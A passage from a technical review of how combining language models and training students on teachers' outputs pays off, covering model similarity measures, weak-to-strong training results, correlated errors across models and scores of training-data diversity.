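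The results for trained aggregators lead to a similar estimate. Majority voting, which only counts answers, achieved 76% of the synthesizer's gain over a single answer on MATH-500, and about two-thirds of AggLM's gain with either set of candidates.

Another AggLM experiment tested whether learning to combine answers makes a model better at solving problems by itself. A model trained on both tasks scored 45.7% when it combined eight candidate answers and 34.3% when it worked alone, compared with 33.0% alone before training. A model trained only to solve the same problems scored 34.5% alone, so practice at combining answers did not improve the model's ability to solve problems without candidates.

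These shares do not apply directly to Mixture of Opinions (MoO). Its student, Llama, learned from reference solutions, and without training it used its advisers' answers so badly that they lowered its score. Any benefit without training would therefore have to come from a vote. The GSM8K results of Choi and colleagues suggest that a vote could account for all of MoO's gain on that benchmark. The AggLM result gives little reason to expect that the student would keep the gain without the advisers' answers.

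## Whether differences between models predict the gain

If a student improves because of knowledge its teacher has and it lacks, training should help more when the two models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with small teachers and larger students. They measured how similar the models in each pair were before training, then checked whether less similar pairs gained more. The students learned from labels alone, without written reasoning.

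### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues' similarity measure therefore subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracies would produce by themselves:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than by chance, and a score near 1 means their answers are almost identical.

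Take 100 questions with two options each, and suppose the student gets 70 right and the supervisor 80. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56 questions and both are wrong on 6. With only two options, two wrong answers always match, so the expected agreement is 62%. If the models actually agree on 80 questions, their similarity is $(0.80-0.62)/(1-0.62) = 0.47$. The accuracies stay the same in every row of this table:

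| Similarity | Questions they agree on | Only the supervisor is right | Only the student is right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 62 | 24 | 14 |
| 0.47 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.74 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

The least similar supervisor could correct 24 of the student's 30 mistakes, while the most similar one could correct only 10. But the least similar supervisor could also mislead the student on 14 questions the student already gets right.

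When a question has $m$ options, two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, and the expected agreement becomes

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies. The full measure also takes account of confidence. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.3, their agreement on that question is $0.9\times0.7 + 0.1\times0.3 = 0.66$. The accuracies in the formula are then the average probabilities that the models give to the right answers.

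### Similarity and the accuracy gap

Goel and colleagues paired each of four weak models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students of 7 to 9 billion, making 12 pairs. They trained each pair on 15 language tasks from the original OpenAI study, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a film review is positive. Every task had two possible answers.

Each supervisor learned a task from about 5,000 correctly labelled examples, then labelled another 5,000 for the student. The researchers measured similarity on 1,000 separate questions before training the student, and measured accuracy on 5,000 test questions. Similarity could therefore be used to predict the gain, unlike the misfit in the theory discussed earlier, which depends on the trained student.

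Across the 180 training runs, the correlation between supervisor-student similarity and the student's gain was −0.85, so students tended to gain more from less similar supervisors. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the untrained student, the correlation was −0.35.

The drop means that much of the original relationship also reflects how far ahead the supervisor was. For example, a student that has not learned a task and guesses has about zero similarity to any supervisor, and it has a lot to gain from any supervisor that does better than guessing. Low similarity would then predict a large gain even if the two models had no complementary strengths.

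The controlled figure is a partial correlation. If $x$ is similarity, $y$ is the gain and $z$ is the accuracy gap, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If the accuracy gap were correlated equally strongly with similarity and with the gain, both correlations would need a size of about 0.88 for controlling for the gap to change the correlation between similarity and the gain from −0.85 to −0.35. Squaring these two values shows that similarity alone accounts for 72% of the variation in the gain, and for 12% of the variation that remains after controlling for the accuracy gap.

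Goel and colleagues report that the partial correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the 180 runs are not independent. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs on the same task. With 15 independent observations, a partial correlation of −0.35 would have a p-value of about 0.2.

They also left out three smaller supervisors because some of their students got worse. Those supervisors had been less accurate than the students on some tasks, which is the case of most interest for weak-to-strong training. The average accuracies in the remaining runs were:

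| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5 |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3 |
| Either the supervisor or the student trained on true labels is right | 89.2 |

On average, supervisors were smaller than their students but 4.1 points more accurate. Students gained an average of 7.4 points. More than half of that gain brought them level with their supervisors, and the other 3.3 points put them ahead.

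*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), a mathematical analysis, also predicts that the gain grows as the teacher and student become less similar. But it analyzes a simplified setting, and the experiment by Goel and colleagues does not isolate the effect of similarity. Goel and colleagues write that establishing causation would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. A developer could approximate this by training the same student on the same task with each of several equally accurate supervisors that differ in how similar they are to the student.

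### Where the trained student was right

To look for complementary knowledge more directly, Goel and colleagues compared the supervisor with a copy of the student model trained on true labels. They divided the test questions according to which of these two models was right, then measured the accuracy of the student trained on the supervisor's labels. The approximate size of each group follows from the average accuracies above:

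| Which model is right | Share of test questions | Accuracy of the weakly trained student |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 76% | 97.2 |
| Only the copy trained on true labels | 10% | 71.9 |
| Only the supervisor | 3% | 42.2 |
| Neither | 11% | 12.2 |

Goel and colleagues attribute the 71.9% to elicitation, because the supervisor was wrong on those questions and could not have taught the student the answers. They attribute the 42.2% to complementary knowledge, because even true labels had not led the larger model to the right answers.

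A copy of the same student model got every question in this group wrong. If the student had learned nothing new from the supervisor's labels, it would probably have repeated most of those errors. Guessing, which would score 50% on either group, is therefore a misleading baseline for the student's 42.2%.

It would not have repeated all of them, since retraining changes some answers at random. When Goel and colleagues trained on a different half of the true labels, about 10% or 11% of the predictions flipped. The student was also right on 12.2% of the questions that both other models missed, which they attribute mostly to random flips. If random flips also account for about 12 of the 42.2 points, the supervisor's knowledge would explain the other 30 or so.

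The baseline is probably too low. A model's predictions are most likely to flip when it is nearly undecided, which is probably more common on questions that only one of two models gets right than on questions that both get wrong. A better baseline would be the score of another copy of the student, trained on true labels, on the questions that only the supervisor got right. The untrained student's score on the same questions would show how many it could already answer. Goel and colleagues report neither score.

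Every question had two options, so when the supervisor and the copy trained on true labels disagreed, the weakly trained student had to match one of them. It matched the supervisor in 42.2% of the disagreements where the supervisor was right and 28.1% of those where the supervisor was wrong. The two rates would have been the same if the student had picked up the supervisor's answers regardless of whether they were correct. The 14-point difference suggests that the student was somewhat selective, perhaps because it had already partly learned some of the answers.

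On the training questions, the student gave the supervisor's answer 59% of the time when the supervisor was right and 44% when it was wrong. Both rates were about 16 points lower on new questions, so some of what the student learned from the supervisor was specific to the training examples.

Pairing a student with a supervisor from a different model family made little difference here. On questions that only the supervisor got right, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 45.2% with a Gemma supervisor and an average of 47.8% with supervisors from other families. The Qwen student scored 36.9% with a Qwen supervisor and 38.4% with the others, and the Llama student scored 41.7% with a Llama supervisor and 41.3% with the others.

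These questions are also too few to explain much of the overall gain. They make up 3% of the test, and the student answered 42.2% of them correctly, which adds about 1.2 points to its accuracy. Complementary knowledge may also have helped on the much larger group of questions that both models got right, but the four-way split cannot separate its effect from elicitation there. The split also does not separate what the supervisor already knew from what it learned from the 5,000 true labels, which the student never saw.

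### Scoring the variety of the training data

A developer can also measure variety within the training data rather than between the models. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) did this with datasets of fixed size, so more text could not be mistaken for greater diversity.

Their score, G-Vendi, is based on how each example would change a model. For every problem and solution, they calculated the gradient of the training loss in a small model with half a billion parameters. The gradient gives the direction in which training on that example would move the parameters. They then used the Vendi score, introduced earlier for the answers in a prompt, to measure how varied these directions are. Examples that push the model in the same direction add little to the score, even if their wording is very different.

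In one problem, Jenny has 6 Pokémon cards, Orlando has 2 more than Jenny, and Richard has three times as many as Orlando, and the task is to find the total. A standard measure of similarity in meaning matched this problem with another about Pokémon cards, while the gradients matched it with one about lemons that also requires working out several people's amounts from one another and adding them up.

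Jung and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write 1.5 million mathematics problems and solutions. From these they selected training sets of 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each. They did the same for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and used 300 training sets across the two tasks.

Among the mathematics sets with 100,000 examples, G-Vendi had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance on seven benchmarks that differed from the problems used to start the generation, compared with 0.75 for the measure based on meaning. Some diverse sets of 10,000 examples did better than less diverse sets of 100,000. On tests from GSM8K and MATH, which had supplied the starting problems, diversity mattered less and the amount of data mattered more.

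The correlation is so high partly because Jung and colleagues made the sets differ unusually widely in diversity. Randomly selected sets were almost equally diverse, so the team built some sets by repeatedly adding examples similar to those already chosen. Avoiding so many near-duplicates may help far more than adding variety to an ordinary dataset would.

A more direct experiment compared two datasets that differed in where the generator got its ideas. The first started from 10,000 sample problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of imaginary people, used to vary the output). The second started from 100 sample problems and 10,000 personas. Students trained on 10,000 examples from the first dataset scored 54.8 on the unfamiliar benchmarks, while those trained on 10,000 from the second scored 38.2. The second dataset had the higher diversity score by meaning but the lower G-Vendi score.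 Varied solution methods helped the students more than varied characters and topics did.

All this variety came from a single source model, so the results support training on varied data but don't show that a developer needs several teachers. The problems varied as well as the solutions, and the model that wrote them was far larger than the students. Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi predicts performance only when data quality is carefully controlled, and that it should not be the only basis for comparing datasets produced in different ways. Adding a weaker teacher changes both the variety and the quality of the data, so a higher G-Vendi score alone would not show that the addition was worthwhile.

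### Capable models share more mistakes

A model can learn less from another model if both fail on the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

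Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would pick the same wrong option more often than if they chose at random. But agreement also rose with accuracy. In a regression on the Helm data, two models that were each one standard deviation above average accuracy agreed on about 13.5 percentage points more of the questions they both got wrong than two models of average accuracy did. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy added 5.0 points and coming from the same company added 6.6.

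Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had higher similarity, and question difficulty explained little of the increase.

The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The base versions of Falcon3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had a similarity of 0.04, compared with 0.17 for their instruction-tuned versions. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers use similar instruction data.

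Models' errors also overlap on questions without fixed options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the variance formula given earlier, averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 would reduce the error variance by only 15%, assuming the models' errors are equally large.

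Gains from mixing models of similar ability should therefore shrink as the models improve. In the example of the student with 70 right answers and the supervisor with 80, raising the similarity from 0 to 0.74 cut the number of mistakes the supervisor could correct from 24 to 10. Pairs with unequal abilities may do better. The regression by Kim and colleagues predicts that a model one standard deviation above average and another one standard deviation below would share fewer wrong answers than an average pair, but only by 2 to 3 points. The weaker model would also supply more wrong answers of its own.

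*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026, not the Chen of the Mixture of Opinions study) measured how often every model in a group gets the same problem wrong. The 67 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 problems from MATH-500, all 67 were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. Calculations based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. When GPQA Diamond questions were asked without answer options, the models all failed on 12.7% of them.

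A vote cannot be right on those questions, but a model that writes a new answer, like the trained synthesizer described earlier, sometimes can. Even when some model is right, it may be hard to predict which one. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of the questions. Chen tried four programs that predicted which model to ask, and the best one achieved only 9% of the available gain.

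### Choosing models for their differences

Picking models from different families is a simple way to look for complementary strengths, but recent evidence that it works is weak. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) applied simple classifiers to the internal activations of 15 open models from five families to read whether each model judged a statement to be true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

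The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two models accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both accept a false statement is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false statements, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false statements that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%. A developer who accepted a less accurate model for variety could easily end up with more shared errors.

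*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small study, found that how much two systems' errors differed predicted the gain better than whether their models came from different families. Replacing one model's judgments with a second system's output raised accuracy by 10.0 points when their errors were least alike and by 3.0 points when they were most alike. Using an auditor from a different family did not make the errors less alike. The study tested only six configurations, so the pattern could be a coincidence, but it agrees with the Mixture of Opinions experiment, where advisers from another family added little.

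Measures of diversity can also be measures of accuracy in disguise. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (a different Kim), examined one that counts the questions that two models do not both get right. Simple counting shows that

$$\text{diversity} = 2(1-\text{average accuracy}) - \text{share both get wrong}$$

Across groups of three models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the average error rate, so using it to choose the most "diverse" models would mostly mean choosing the least accurate ones.

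Kim also measured how often pairs of models were both wrong. Groups with fewer shared errors gained more from voting, but as in Goel and colleagues' results, the relationship weakened under stricter controls for accuracy. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, the correlation went from −0.40 to −0.28 when Kim controlled for each member's accuracy instead of the best and average accuracies. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it went from −0.52 to −0.20. In every group of three, another member could answer some questions that the best one missed. But a majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of groups on MMLU-Pro and 5% on TruthfulQA.

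A modest effect of diversity remains in a larger set of tests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. It measured diversity by how much better a compression program could shorten two models' responses together than separately, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. The more patterns the responses share, the lower the diversity score.

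Pairs of models with higher diversity shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested, even after controls for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The average correlation was −0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to −0.12). Under a majority vote, groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally accurate groups, and slightly more correct ones. The measure doesn't require an answer key, so a developer could use it to choose teachers before collecting any traces. However, Tieman and Markou tested it only on combined answers and did not train a student.
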